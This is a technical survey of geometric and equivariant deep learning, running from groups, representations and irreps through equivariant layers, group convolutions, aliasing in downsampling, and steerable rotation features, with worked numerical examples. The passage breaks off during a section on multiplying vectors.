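# Geometric and equivariant deep learning, and the representations that networks learn

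## Symmetry, groups and the two meanings of "representation"

Geometric deep learning is the branch of machine learning that designs neural networks around the symmetries of their data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters) arranged in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some property of a thing unchanged. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when shifted ten pixels to the left, and a water molecule in empty space has the same energy whichever way it points. An ordinary network has to learn such facts from its examples, while a geometric network's architecture makes them hold before training starts.

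Definitions of geometric deep learning vary a little. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) ties it to data with non-Euclidean structure, such as graphs and curved surfaces. The Gradient's *Towards Geometric Deep Learning*, a history by four of the field's leading researchers, uses it as an umbrella term for any machine learning approach based on symmetry and invariance. An ordinary image network counts as geometric under this wider definition.

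### Groups, actions and orbits

A *group* is a set of transformations that one can compose and undo. The four quarter-turns of a square (by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) form a group. Doing any two in a row gives one of the four, the turn by 0 degrees does nothing, and a turn by 270 degrees undoes a turn by 90. The formal definition adds only that when three transformations are composed, the bracketing doesn't affect the result. The order can matter. An equilateral triangle has six symmetries, three rotations and three reflections, and reflecting it and then rotating it by 120 degrees gives a different result from rotating it first. Groups in which order never matters, such as the quarter-turns, are called commutative, or Abelian.

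The definition allows the elements of a group to be anything. Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Deep Learning*, point out that the triangle's six symmetries compose in the same way as the six reorderings of three items, so mathematicians treat the two as one group. An *action* connects an abstract group to data by specifying what each transformation does to each input. A rotation g of the plane moves points, so it also turns any image x on the plane, by the formula (gx)(u) = x(g⁻¹u). This means that the turned image has the same colour at a point u as the original has at g⁻¹u, the point that g moves to u. The *orbit* of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group produces. Most pictures have an orbit of four under quarter-turns, but a plain disc in the middle of the frame has an orbit of one.

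The list x = (1, 2, 4, 8) and the group of cyclic shifts give a small example of how functions can behave over an orbit. A cyclic shift moves every entry the same number of places to the right, and entries that fall off the end return at the front. The orbit of x has four members: (1, 2, 4, 8), (8, 1, 2, 4), (4, 8, 1, 2) and (2, 4, 8, 1).

| Function | Output for (1, 2, 4, 8) | Output for (8, 1, 2, 4) |
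|---|---|---|
| Subtract from each entry its left neighbour | (−7, 1, 2, 4) | (4, −7, 1, 2) |
| Multiply each entry by its position | (1, 4, 12, 32) | (8, 2, 6, 16) |
| Add up all the entries | 15 | 15 |

The subtraction, which treats the last entry as the first one's left neighbour, commutes with the shift. Shifting the list and then subtracting gives the same result as subtracting and then shifting. A function is *equivariant* if its output transforms in a known way when its input does, or f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x), where ρ(g) is the transformation of the output. The multiplication is not equivariant under the shift, because its rule for position one differs from its rule for position four. Shifting its output for the original list would give (32, 1, 4, 12), but multiplying the shifted list gives none of those numbers. The sum is *invariant*, which means the shift leaves it unchanged, or f(gx) =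 f(x).

Gerken, Aronsson and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Deep Learning and Equivariant Neural Networks*, write equivariance as N(Tx) = T′N(x). Invariance is the case in which T′ does nothing. The right T′ depends on the task. A network that decides whether a picture shows a dog should be invariant to shifts, while one that labels every pixel as road or not-road has to move its labels along with the picture. In their third case, object detection, the network outputs class probabilities and three vectors at each pixel, one for a corner of a bounding box and two for its sides. If the picture is rotated, the probabilities move to a new pixel unchanged, while the vectors move and also rotate.

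As *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) notes, a composition of equivariant functions is itself equivariant, so designers can make a network equivariant by making each layer equivariant.

### Internal representations and group representations

"Representation" has two meanings in this field, and authors sometimes use both within a few lines. People who train networks mean the *internal representation*, which is the activations, or numbers, that encode a network's input at some layer. Mathematicians mean a *group representation*, a rule ρ that assigns an invertible matrix to each transformation so that composing transformations multiplies their matrices: ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks* (2025) describes a group representation as a way of encoding abstract group elements as matrix actions on vector spaces.

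One representation of the cyclic shifts of a four-entry list maps the shift by one place to the 4 × 4 matrix S with rows (0, 0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying (1, 2, 4, 8) by S gives (8, 1, 2, 4). The square of S shifts the list by two places, and the fourth power of S is the identity matrix, just as four shifts return the list to its original order. Because these matrices only reorder entries, this is a *permutation representation*.

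An equivariant network has both kinds of representation. Suppose a layer outputs 64 numbers, h(x), for a picture x. These numbers are the internal representation of x, and they depend on the input and change during training. Equivariance requires a 64 × 64 matrix ρ(g) for each transformation g, with h(gx) = ρ(g)h(x). These matrices form the group representation, and they are usually part of the design and the same for all inputs. A feature that transforms by a known group representation is called a *steerable feature*. Knowing ρ lets us calculate how the 64 numbers change when the picture turns, but it doesn't tell us what they encode about the picture.

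### Irreducible representations

Many group representations split into smaller ones. In suitable coordinates, all the matrices ρ(g) are block-diagonal with their blocks in the same places, and each block acts only on its own coordinates. An *irreducible representation*, or *irrep*, is one that cannot be split further. *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025) states that every representation of a finite group is a sum of irreps, some of which may occur several times.

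For cyclic shifts, the irreps are the Fourier modes. Mode k of a list of n values is a wave that completes k cycles along the list. Its entry at position u is e^(2πiku/n), with positions counted from 0 and i the square root of −1. For n = 4 the modes are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, i, −1, −i), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −i, −1, i). Shifting mode k by one place multiplies it by e^(−2πik/n), so each mode spans a one-dimensional space that every shift maps to itself. Bronstein and colleagues derive the discrete Fourier transform as the change of coordinates that makes the shift matrix diagonal.

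In those coordinates, up to a constant factor, (1, 2, 4, 8) becomes (15, −3+6i, −5, −3−6i), and the shifted list becomes (15, 6+3i, 5, 6−3i). The shift multiplies the four coefficients by 1, −i, −1 and i. Their sizes (15, about 6.7, 5 and about 6.7) don't change, so the sizes are invariant. Most networks compute with real numbers, where the second and fourth modes combine into one two-dimensional irrep. Its coordinates are the first entry of the list minus the third, and the second minus the fourth. They are (−3, −6) before the shift and (6, −3) after it, so the shift rotates the pair, plotted as an arrow in the plane, by a quarter-turn.

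Over the complex numbers, every irrep of a finite commutative group is one-dimensional. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) explains that non-commutative finite groups also need larger matrices. For example, the group of six symmetries of an equilateral triangle has two one-dimensional irreps and a two-dimensional one.

The rotations of three-dimensional space form an infinite, non-commutative group. One of its two simplest irreps assigns the number 1 to every rotation, and quantities that transform by it are *scalars*, such as an energy or a temperature. The other assigns to each rotation R its own 3 × 3 matrix, and quantities that transform by it are *vectors*, such as a force. A vector does not split into smaller parts because no line or plane through the origin stays in place under every rotation. A feature with one energy and one force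 has four numbers, and its matrices have a 1 × 1 block and a 3 × 3 block. Researchers number these types by *tensor order* ℓ, with 0 for scalars, 1 for vectors, and 2 and above for higher tensors.

### Inductive bias, and two running examples

Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning method favour some of these functions over others, and it can come from the architecture, a penalty on large weights or the training algorithm. Bronstein and colleagues argue that smoothness is too weak a bias for data with many dimensions. They divide a d-dimensional space into 2^d cells and put a smooth bump in each, pointing up or down at random. Examples from one cell don't reveal the direction of the bump in another, so learning the whole function requires examples from every cell. For d = 100 there are about 10³⁰ cells, and even a small photograph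 has thousands of dimensions.

Symmetry narrows the set of candidate functions, since an invariant classifier must give the same answer for every input in an orbit. A small group narrows it only modestly. With quarter-turns, for example, each orbit contains at most four inputs. Bronstein and colleagues concede that symmetry leaves too many functions, even when they add a tolerance for small distortions. They therefore introduce a second principle, *scale separation*, which lets a network first process local patterns and then work on coarser versions of the input. The right symmetry also depends on the task. In their example, a tissue slide may lie either way up under the microscope, so a flipped image is equivalent to the original, but a flipped road sign may mean something else.

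Images under quarter-turns are the simpler of two examples that recur throughout this subject. The group has four elements, and a 90-degree turn only reorders the pixels of a square image because it maps the grid exactly onto itself. A 30-degree turn would require blending some neighbouring pixels. A network that decides whether a tissue slide contains a tumour should be invariant to quarter-turns, and one that outlines the tumour should be equivariant.

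The other example is the *interatomic potential*, a model that predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them from their positions. Chemists and materials scientists simulate how a molecule folds or a crystal melts by repeatedly computing the forces and moving each atom a tiny step. Traditional hand-made formulas are faster than quantum-mechanical calculations but less accurate. Researchers typically train machine-learned potentials on the results of quantum calculations, aiming for both speed and accuracy.

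Rotating all the atomic positions r by R leaves the energy invariant, E(Rr) = E(r), and rotates the forces in the same way, F(Rr) = RF(r). If two atoms attract each other along the x-axis with a force of 2 units, then after a quarter-turn about the z-axis they attract each other along the y-axis with the same force. In a model that computes forces as the negative gradient of its energy, F = −∇E, the rule for forces follows from the rule for energy. Differentiating both sides of E(Rr) = E(r) gives Rᵀ∇E(Rr) = ∇E(r), and multiplying by R gives ∇E(Rr) = R∇E(r). A *direct-force model*, which outputs forces without deriving them from an energy, has to satisfy the rule in some other way.

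A graph neural network treats atoms as nodes and passes information along the edges between them. The order in which the atoms are listed makes no difference to it. *Geometrically Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that such networks always respect reordering but do not inherently respect the translations, rotations and reflections of a graph whose nodes have positions in space.

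### From Klein's programme to the 2021 blueprint

Researchers in geometric deep learning trace their approach to Felix Klein's Erlangen Programme of 1872. Mathematicians by then had several geometries but no clear account of how they were related. Klein, a new professor at Erlangen, proposed defining each geometry by a group of transformations and studying the properties that the group leaves unchanged. In Euclidean geometry, these properties include lengths and angles, which rotations and translations preserve. Affine geometry has a larger group of transformations, which preserve parallelism but generally not lengths or angles. Bronstein and colleagues saw a similar lack of order among neural network architectures and proposed organising them by their symmetries too.

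Klein's work was linked to deep learning only in retrospect. As The Gradient relates, group theory did enter machine learning early, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that the output of an invariant network depends only on orbits, and used the result to show what simple networks could not learn. But the networks that made symmetry useful in practice came from neuroscience. Kunihiko Fukushima modelled his neocognitron on the visual cortex. It used the same learned weights at every position and a pooling step that blurred exact location, so users no longer had to centre a character before the network could read it. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories replaced its complicated filters with plain linear ones, trained the weights by gradient descent, and used the network to read handwritten digits on envelopes for the US Postal Service. Their design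 became the convolutional neural network. In 2012 one such network beat hand-crafted methods by a large margin in ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest, and deep learning won broad acceptance over the following years. Graph neural networks developed separately, with roots in the indexing of chemical compounds.

The 2021 synthesis by Michael Bronstein, Joan Bruna, Taco Cohen and Petar Veličković, subtitled "Grids, Groups, Graphs, Geodesics, and Gauges", reads all of these as instances of one blueprint. (On the project's website Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues announce a final version from MIT Press for 2026.) An invariant network has the form

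f = A ∘ σ_J ∘ B_J ∘ P_(J−1) ∘ … ∘ P_1 ∘ σ_1 ∘ B_1,

which one reads from right to left. Each B is a linear equivariant layer (for shifts, a convolution), each σ applies a nonlinear function to every position separately, each P coarsens the input, and A is a final invariant pooling step such as a sum or an average.

The list of four numbers shows why the equivariant layers have to come before the pooling. A linear function that is invariant to shifts can depend only on the average of the entries, so it gives the same output for (1, 2, 4, 8) and (1, 4, 2, 8), although neither is a shift of the other. Subtracting left neighbours (B), squaring the results (σ) and then adding them up (A) gives 70 for the first list and all its shifts, but 98 for the second.

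Coarsening weakens the guarantee. For example, if a P step keeps only the first and third of the squared differences, the total is 53 for (1, 2, 4, 8) but 17 for its shift by one place. Gerken and colleagues list max pooling, a common coarsening step that keeps the largest value in each patch, among the layers that are not equivariant. Many convolutional networks used in practice are therefore only approximately equivariant to shifts.

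Bronstein and colleagues fit other designs into the same scheme by changing the domain and the group. Translations of a grid give convolutional networks, and rotations of a sphere give spherical ones. Reorderings give graph networks and transformers, the architecture behind current language models, if we ignore the position information that language models add to their input.

### Interpretability and predictability

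Advocates of such networks claim benefits beyond accuracy. *Current Symmetry Group Equivariant Convolution Frameworks for Representation Learning* (2024), a review, attributes "improved generalization and interpretability" to architectures with equivariant features. Whether built-in symmetry makes a network easier to interpret is an empirical question. There is some reason to expect that knowing how features transform helps a person work out what they encode, since the designer has already sorted them into scalars, vectors and so on. But a feature that rotates like a vector could represent a force, an edge in a picture or something people have no word for.

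The case for predictability has a firmer basis. If a model is exactly equivariant, its output for one input determines its outputs over the whole orbit, so nobody needs to test them separately. People who rely on a model also want to forecast what it will do on unfamiliar inputs, and how fast its errors will fall as its developers add data, parameters and compute. Equivariance is of limited help here, because it only relates outputs for inputs in the same orbit. A classifier invariant to quarter-turns that mistakes one picture of a dog for a wolf will make the same mistake in all four orientations, but its invariance doesn't determine how it will classify a picture of a different dog.

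## How symmetry fixes the weights of a layer

Most layers of a neural network multiply their input x by a matrix W of learned weights and then apply a nonlinear function. Suppose that the designer has chosen how the layer's input and output should transform, by group representations ρ_in and ρ_out. The multiplication is equivariant if Wρ_in(g)x = ρ_out(g)Wx. This has to hold for every x, so the matrices themselves must be equal:

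Wρ_in(g) = ρ_out(g)W for every g in the group.

These equations are linear in the entries of W, and sums and multiples of solutions are also solutions. A programmer can therefore solve them once, before training, for a list of basis matrices B₁, …, B_k and write W = w₁B₁ + … + w_kB_k. Training adjusts only the k coefficients, and W satisfies the constraint whatever values they take. If the equation holds for g and for h, it also holds for gh, so for cyclic shifts it is enough to solve it for the shift by one place.

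### Shifts, sets and graphs

A layer from four values to four values has 16 weights. If its input and output both transform by the shift matrix S, equivariance requires WS = SW. This means that W_uv = W_(u+1)(v+1), where W_uv is the weight from input position v to output position u and positions are counted in a circle. The weights are therefore equal along each wrapped diagonal, and W has rows (a, d, c, b), (b, a, d, c), (c, b, a, d) and (d, c, b, a). The four free weights are a for an entry itself, b for its left neighbour, c for the entry two places away and d for its right neighbour. With a = 1, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the layer subtracts from each entry its left neighbour.

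Mathematicians call such a matrix *circulant*. Multiplying by it is a convolution, since the same weights apply at every position. In Fourier coordinates the matrix is diagonal, with one free number for each of the four irreps.

Convolutional networks for images restrict the weights more than symmetry requires. An unconstrained layer from a 28 × 28 image to an output of the same size has 784² = 614,656 weights. Equivariance to cyclic shifts leaves 784, one for each displacement between an input and an output pixel. A typical convolutional layer has only nine, because its designer assumes that nearby pixels matter most and sets all weights outside a 3 × 3 window to zero.

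If the four values form a set, their order carries no information, and W has to commute with all 24 reorderings. A reordering can move any position to any other, so the four diagonal weights are equal. It can also move any pair of different positions to any other such pair, so the twelve remaining weights are equal too. This gives W = aI + b11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones. The layer has two free weights, a and b, however large the set is. With a = 4 and b = −1, the layer turns (1, 2, 4, 8) into (−11, −7, 1, 17), which is four times each entry minus the total of 15.

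In *Deep Sets*, Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) proved that a layer of this kind is equivariant to reordering exactly when its weights have this form. If each member of the set has several features, a and b become matrices. They also built invariant networks that process each member separately, add up the results and process the sum. In one experiment, they trained such a network to add at most ten digits and tested it on up to 100. It kept its accuracy much better than recurrent networks, which process the digits in order. The task suits the architecture unusually well because the right answer is a sum.

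Graphs also have data on pairs of nodes, such as the bond between two atoms, which fit in an n × n table. Reordering the nodes reorders the rows and columns of the table together. A weight now has four indices, two for the input pair and two for the output pair, and the constraint makes weights equal if their indices coincide in the same pattern. Four indices can coincide or differ in 15 ways, so Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant and Equivariant Graph Networks*, found 15 free weights for an equivariant layer. They found two for an invariant layer, one for the sum of the diagonal entries and one for the sum of the rest. The number of weights doesn't depend on n, so one trained network can process graphs of different sizes. *A Practical Method for Constructing Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons for Arbitrary Matrix Groups* (2021) points out that the count of 15 is too high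 for very small graphs. With three nodes, for example, four indices cannot all differ, which leaves 14.

*Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) presents these layers as a more general alternative to *message passing*, in which every node adds up its neighbours' features and applies the same learned function to the sum.

### Convolution over positions and orientations

Suppose a layer outputs one number per pixel and should be equivariant to quarter-turns of a picture as well as to shifts. Equivariance to shifts makes the layer a convolution with some filter ψ, a small grid of weights. Equivariance to quarter-turns also requires that a quarter-turn leave ψ unchanged, so a 3 × 3 filter has only three free weights: one for the centre, one shared by the four corners and one shared by the four sides. Such a filter responds in the same way to a horizontal edge and a vertical one.

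Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, avoided this limitation by giving each feature an orientation as well as a position. Their features are functions on the group p4, which consists of all combinations of shifts and quarter-turns. In practice, as *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) explains, the channels of the network come in groups of four, one for each quarter-turn. (A channel, or feature map, is a grid with one number per pixel.)

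The first layer *lifts* the image f from positions to positions and orientations:

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y f(y)ψ(g⁻¹y).

Here y runs over the pixels and g combines a shift with a quarter-turn. The formula is an ordinary convolution of the image with ψ and with each of its three rotated copies. Suppose ψ subtracts from each pixel the brightness of its right-hand neighbour. The copies turned anticlockwise by 90, 180 and 270 degrees then subtract the brightness of the neighbour above, to the left and below, respectively. In a picture with a bright left half (1) and a dark right half (0), a bright pixel at the boundary has the four outputs (1, 0, 0, 0). Turning the picture anticlockwise by 90 degrees puts the dark half on top, and the same pixel, in its new place, has the outputs (0, 1, 0, 0). The contents of each feature map have turned with the picture and moved to the next orientation, so the orientation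 coordinate again undergoes the cyclic shift of four values.

Later layers receive features that already have an orientation, so their filters need one too, and the sum runs over the whole group:

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h f(h)ψ(g⁻¹h), with h in G.

One 3 × 3 filter now has four planes, one for each input orientation, and 36 weights. To rotate the filter by 90°, the program rotates each plane and shifts the planes by one place in the cycle of orientations. The filter and its three rotated copies produce four output maps from the same 36 weights, whereas an unconstrained convolution would need 144. If the filter covers a single pixel, the layer reduces to the 4 × 4 circulant matrix. A larger filter can detect combinations of features, such as a corner formed by an edge facing right and an edge facing up beside it. Its copies detect the same corner in the other three orientations.

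Equivariance follows from a change of variable. If a transformation u acts on the input, the output at g becomes

Σ_h f(u⁻¹h)ψ(g⁻¹h) = Σ_h f(h)ψ(g⁻¹uh) = Σ_h f(h)ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹h),

which is the original output at u⁻¹g. By the rule for transforming functions, this is the original output transformed by u.

After the last convolution, the network *pools* over orientations by taking the largest of the four numbers at each position. This gives 1 for both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The pooled map turns with the picture. A network that classifies the whole picture also pools over positions. The method saves weights but not arithmetic. Cohen and Welling estimate that a layer takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary convolution with all the rotated copies as separate filters.

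They tested it on rotated MNIST, which has 10,000 randomly rotated handwritten digits for training, 2,000 for choosing the design and 50,000 for testing. Their baseline was an ordinary network of seven convolutional layers with 20 channels each. For the equivariant network, they replaced every convolution with its p4 version, halved the number of filters to keep the number of weights about the same, and pooled over orientations at the end. The error rate fell from 5.03% to 2.28%, compared with 3.98% for the best earlier method. A variant that pooled over orientations after every layer had an error rate of 3.21%. Its later layers could not use how the parts of a digit were turned relative to one another, because the earlier layers had discarded that information.

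The comparison was not entirely equal, because the equivariant network had a larger internal representation and did more computation. It had half as many filters as the baseline but applied each in four orientations, producing 40 feature maps instead of 20. The digits also appeared at all angles, while the architecture guaranteed equivariance only for quarter-turns.

The result has nevertheless held up. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) reports reproducing it, and *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019) found a similar pattern with stronger networks. In the 2019 paper, the error was 2.87% for a conventional network, 1.02% with four orientations and 0.80% with twelve. Using up to 20 orientations brought no further gain.

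### When convolution is the only option

The weights of a shift-equivariant matrix depend only on the displacement v − u. The same argument applies to other groups. Let κ(g, g′) be the weight from the input at g′ to the output at g. Equivariance requires κ(ug, ug′) = κ(g, g′) for every u in the group. Choosing u = g⁻¹ gives κ(g, g′) = κ(e, g⁻¹g′), where e is the transformation that does nothing. The weight therefore depends only on g⁻¹g′, which makes the layer a group convolution.

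Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, proved that a network is equivariant if and only if each of its layers performs a generalised convolution. Their theorem covers networks that alternate linear maps with nonlinear functions of single activations, and it has two main assumptions. The first is that the group is compact. Finite groups and the group of rotations are compact. The group of shifts of an infinite plane is not, but Kondor and Trivedi note that their analysis extends to it with small modifications. The second assumption is that the activations of each layer are indexed by the points of a *homogeneous space*, in which the group can move any point to any other. A sphere is homogeneous under rotations. A plane is homogeneous under shifts, but not under rotations about its origin, because these never move the origin.

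Cohen, Geiger and Weiler (2018), in *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces*, extended the result to features that are vectors or tensors. They assume that the group is locally compact and unimodular. A unimodular group has a measure of volume that is unchanged by multiplication from either side. Shifts, rotations and combinations of the two satisfy both conditions, but shifts combined with rescalings are not unimodular. They present their theory as a new formalism rather than new mathematics, since George Mackey had proved essentially the same results around 1950.

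Once designers have chosen a group and the types of features, the theorem determines the form of the linear layers. They can still choose the size of the filters, the number of channels and the nonlinear functions. But the theorem assumes that the activations of every layer transform by the group, so it doesn't rule out a network that is equivariant only from its input to its final output. It also doesn't cover attention, the central operation in transformers, because the weights in attention depend on the input.

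Most curved surfaces are not homogeneous. On a scanned face, no group of motions can carry the nose to the cheek. A filter that moves across such a surface needs a direction to count as "up" at each point, and the choice is arbitrary. Even on a sphere, no choice of directions is continuous everywhere. A choice of axes at every point is called a *gauge*. In a *gauge-equivariant* network, turning the axes at a point changes the numbers that describe a feature there by a known group representation, but the feature itself stays the same, just as the wind does not change when a forecaster measures its direction from east instead of north. The filters must satisfy a constraint like the one for W, with changes of axes in place of movements of the data.

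### Which nonlinear functions keep equivariance

The nonlinear function between two linear layers has to be equivariant too. Most networks use a *pointwise* function, which applies the same function to each number separately. A common example is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Any pointwise function commutes with reordering, since changing the numbers and then moving them gives the same result as moving them first. Pointwise functions are therefore equivariant for every feature that transforms by a permutation representation, including the entries of a shifted list, the members of a set and the four orientations of a p4 feature.

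Pointwise functions such as the ReLU are generally not equivariant when the group's matrices mix entries. In the two-dimensional irrep of the cyclic shifts, for example, a shift by one place rotates the pair (−3, −6) to (6, −3). The ReLU turns the original pair into (0, 0) and the rotated pair into (6, 0), but no rotation turns (0, 0) into (6, 0). *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (2024) extends a 1996 result for finite groups and classifies the features that allow pointwise functions. It concludes that networks which keep their irreps in separate coordinates can use pointwise functions only if the group leaves all the features unchanged.

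Cohen and colleagues list several alternatives for features such as vectors. A *norm nonlinearity* rescales a vector by a function of its length. A *gated nonlinearity* multiplies the vector by a number between 0 and 1, which the network computes from a separate scalar feature. Both preserve the vector's direction, so they commute with rotation.

Symmetry similarly restricts a layer's biases, the constants it adds to its output. A bias b has to satisfy ρ_out(g)b = b, so the four orientations of a p4 feature share one bias. A vector feature can have no bias, because zero is the only vector that every rotation leaves unchanged.

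### Downsampling and aliasing

Ordinary convolutional networks satisfy these conditions for shifts, apart from effects at the edges of the image, until they reduce the resolution. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with max pooling over pairs of neighbours. The pooling turns (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) into (0, 1, 0, 1), but if the input shifts by one place the result is (1, 1, 1, 1). Zhang splits the pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum at every position, which gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) and is equivariant. The second, *subsampling*, keeps only every second value and breaks the equivariance.

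Subsampling by two is equivariant only to shifts by an even number of pixels, which become shifts by half as many pixels in the output. Each further subsampling by two doubles the required step. After five such stages, a network that Zhang examined was guaranteed to be equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels, the full width of the images. Subsampling can also break equivariance to quarter-turns. A quarter-turn maps the grid formed by the first, third and fifth rows and columns of a 5 × 5 picture onto itself, but not the grid formed by the first and third rows and columns of a 4 × 4 picture.

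The general cause is *aliasing*. When a grid is too coarse for a fine pattern, its samples look like those of a coarser pattern, and which coarse pattern appears depends on where the sampling starts. The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before subsampling. In Zhang's example, a blur with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ changes the two results to (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which are much closer to each other. Blurring in ResNet50, a widely used image network, added 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the filter, to the share of pictures that kept their predicted class when shifted. It also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

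However, blurring does not restore exact symmetry. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that a one-pixel shift could still change the prediction of a network with blurring, with a probability of up to 20% for images unlike the training data.

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes another remedy, choosing which values to keep by a rule based on the values themselves. If Zhang's network always kept the half with the larger total, it would keep (1, 1, 1, 1) both before and after the shift. This *adaptive sampling* makes the classification invariant to cyclic shifts by whole pixels, but a moving camera rarely shifts the image by a whole number of pixels.

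Another source of aliasing matters for fractional shifts. An image on a pixel grid represents a smooth picture with limited detail, and a half-pixel shift means moving the smooth picture and sampling it again. The sharp corner of the ReLU adds arbitrarily fine detail that no grid can fully represent, which causes aliasing. Some normalisation layers, which rescale activations to keep them in a stable range, cause the same problem. According to *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), a normalisation layer that is equivariant to whole-pixel shifts is also equivariant to fractional ones if and only if it does not alias.

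Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, removed all of these sources from ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. They replaced its pointwise function with a quadratic polynomial, which at most doubles the highest frequency in its input. Each layer first moves its features to a finer grid that has room for the new detail, applies the polynomial, blurs and returns to the original grid. They also changed the normalisation so that it rescales all pixels of a layer by the same factor. They compared the result with the original and with adaptive sampling on ImageNet:

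| | Original ConvNeXt | Adaptive sampling | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.12% | 82.11% | 81.04% |
| Same class after a random whole-pixel shift | 94.8% | 99.998% | 100% |
| Same class after a random half-pixel shift | 92.0% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Correct under every shift on a half-pixel grid | 73.65% | 79.68% | 81.04% |
| Training time (hours) | 84 | 93 | 418 |

The exactly symmetric network was thus about one percentage point less accurate and took five times as long to train. Michaeli and colleagues expect that more efficient code would narrow the gap in training time. They attribute most of the loss in accuracy to the new normalisation, so symmetry itself may not be the cause. Their guarantee covers only cyclic shifts, in which whatever leaves the picture on one side returns on the other. When a real camera moves, new content enters the frame, and no architecture can guarantee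 the same answer if the object leaves the frame. In their hardest test of this kind, with shifts of up to ten pixels, the alias-free network still beat the original by 2.9 points.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025) report in *Alias-Free ViT* that vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, are even more sensitive to small shifts than ordinary convolutional networks. They combined alias-free downsampling and nonlinear functions with attention that is equivariant to whole and fractional shifts. Their model had competitive accuracy and was more robust to shifts than other transformers of similar size.

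## Features that rotate with the input

A p4 network applies each filter in four orientations, which suits quarter-turns but not a molecule that can point in any direction. Finer steps need more copies of each filter, and the number grows quickly, as Thomas, Kearnes and colleagues (2018) note in *Tensor field networks*. A step ten times finer takes ten times as many copies in the plane, but a thousand times as many in space, where a rotation has three angles. Steerable filters avoid these copies by combining the responses of a few fixed filters to get the response at any angle.

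### Steering a filter in the plane

Start with a smooth round bump (a Gaussian). Its derivative in the x-direction, G_x, is a filter that responds where brightness changes from left to right. G_y does the same for changes from bottom to top. The derivative in the direction at angle θ is a combination of the two:

G_θ = cos θ · G_x + sin θ · G_y.

Filtering is linear, so the responses combine in the same way as the filters, and a program can compute the response at any angle without building the rotated filter. Suppose G_x and G_y give 3 and 4 at some pixel. The filter at angle θ then gives 3 cos θ + 4 sin θ, which is 3 at 0° and about 4.95 at 45°. The maximum is 5, near 53°, the direction in which brightness changes fastest.

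The pair (3, 4) is a steerable feature. When the picture turns, the pair turns by the same angle, so a quarter-turn anticlockwise gives (−4, 3). A filter that varies as cos kφ around the circle, with finer angular detail for larger k, needs a partner that varies as sin kφ. Turning the picture by α rotates their pair of responses by kα. For k of 1 or more, these pairs are the real irreps of rotation in the plane.

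### Scalars, vectors and higher orders

Rotations in space have larger irreps. A feature of tensor order ℓ has 2ℓ+1 components, so a scalar has one, a vector has three, and an order-2 feature has five. A rotation R multiplies these components by the Wigner D-matrix D^(ℓ)(R), which has 2ℓ+1 rows and columns.

An order-2 feature corresponds to a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix whose diagonal entries add up to zero, which leaves five free numbers. It can describe how an atom's surroundings are stretched along some axes and squeezed along others. Unlike a vector, it does not distinguish a direction from its opposite.

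*Spherical harmonics* turn a direction into a feature of any order. For a unit vector r̂ = (x, y, z), order 0 is a constant and order 1 is the direction itself. Order 2 consists, up to constant factors, of xy, yz, zx, x² − y² and 3z² − 1. Spherical harmonics are the counterparts on a sphere of cos kφ and sin kφ on a circle. They satisfy Y^(ℓ)(Rr̂) = D^(ℓ)(R)Y^(ℓ)(r̂), so rotating the direction and then computing the harmonics gives the same result as computing them first and then applying the D-matrix.

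A network usually stores several channels of each order at each atom. For example, Thomas and colleagues encode two moving masses by giving each point one scalar channel for its mass and two vector channels, one for its velocity and one for its acceleration. Training determines what the channels in the hidden layers encode.

### Multiplying two vectors

Multiplying each component of the vector a = (1, 2, 0) by each component of b = (2, 2, 4) gives nine numbers, which form a table with rows (2, 2, 4), (4, 4, 8) and (0, 0, 0). Rotating both vectors together mixes all nine numbers, but the table is a sum of three parts that never mix.

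The diagonal adds up to 2 + 4 + 0 = 6, which is the dot product. The differences between opposite entries give the cross product: (8 − 0, 0 − 4, 2 − 4) = (8, −4, −2). For the third part, average each pair of opposite entries and subtract a third of the dot product from each diagonal entry. The result is a symmetric matrix with a diagonal of 0, 2 and −2. A quarter-turn about the z-axis, which moves (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z), changes a to (−2, 1, 0) and b to (−2, 2, 4), with these results:

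| Part | Free numbers | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product (order 0) | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Cross product (order 1) | 3 | (8, −4, −2) | (4, 8, −2) |
| Symmetric traceless matrix (order 2) | 5 | rows (0, 3, 2), (3, 2, 4), (2, 4, −2) | rows (2, −3, −4), (−3, 0, 2), (−4, 2, −2) |

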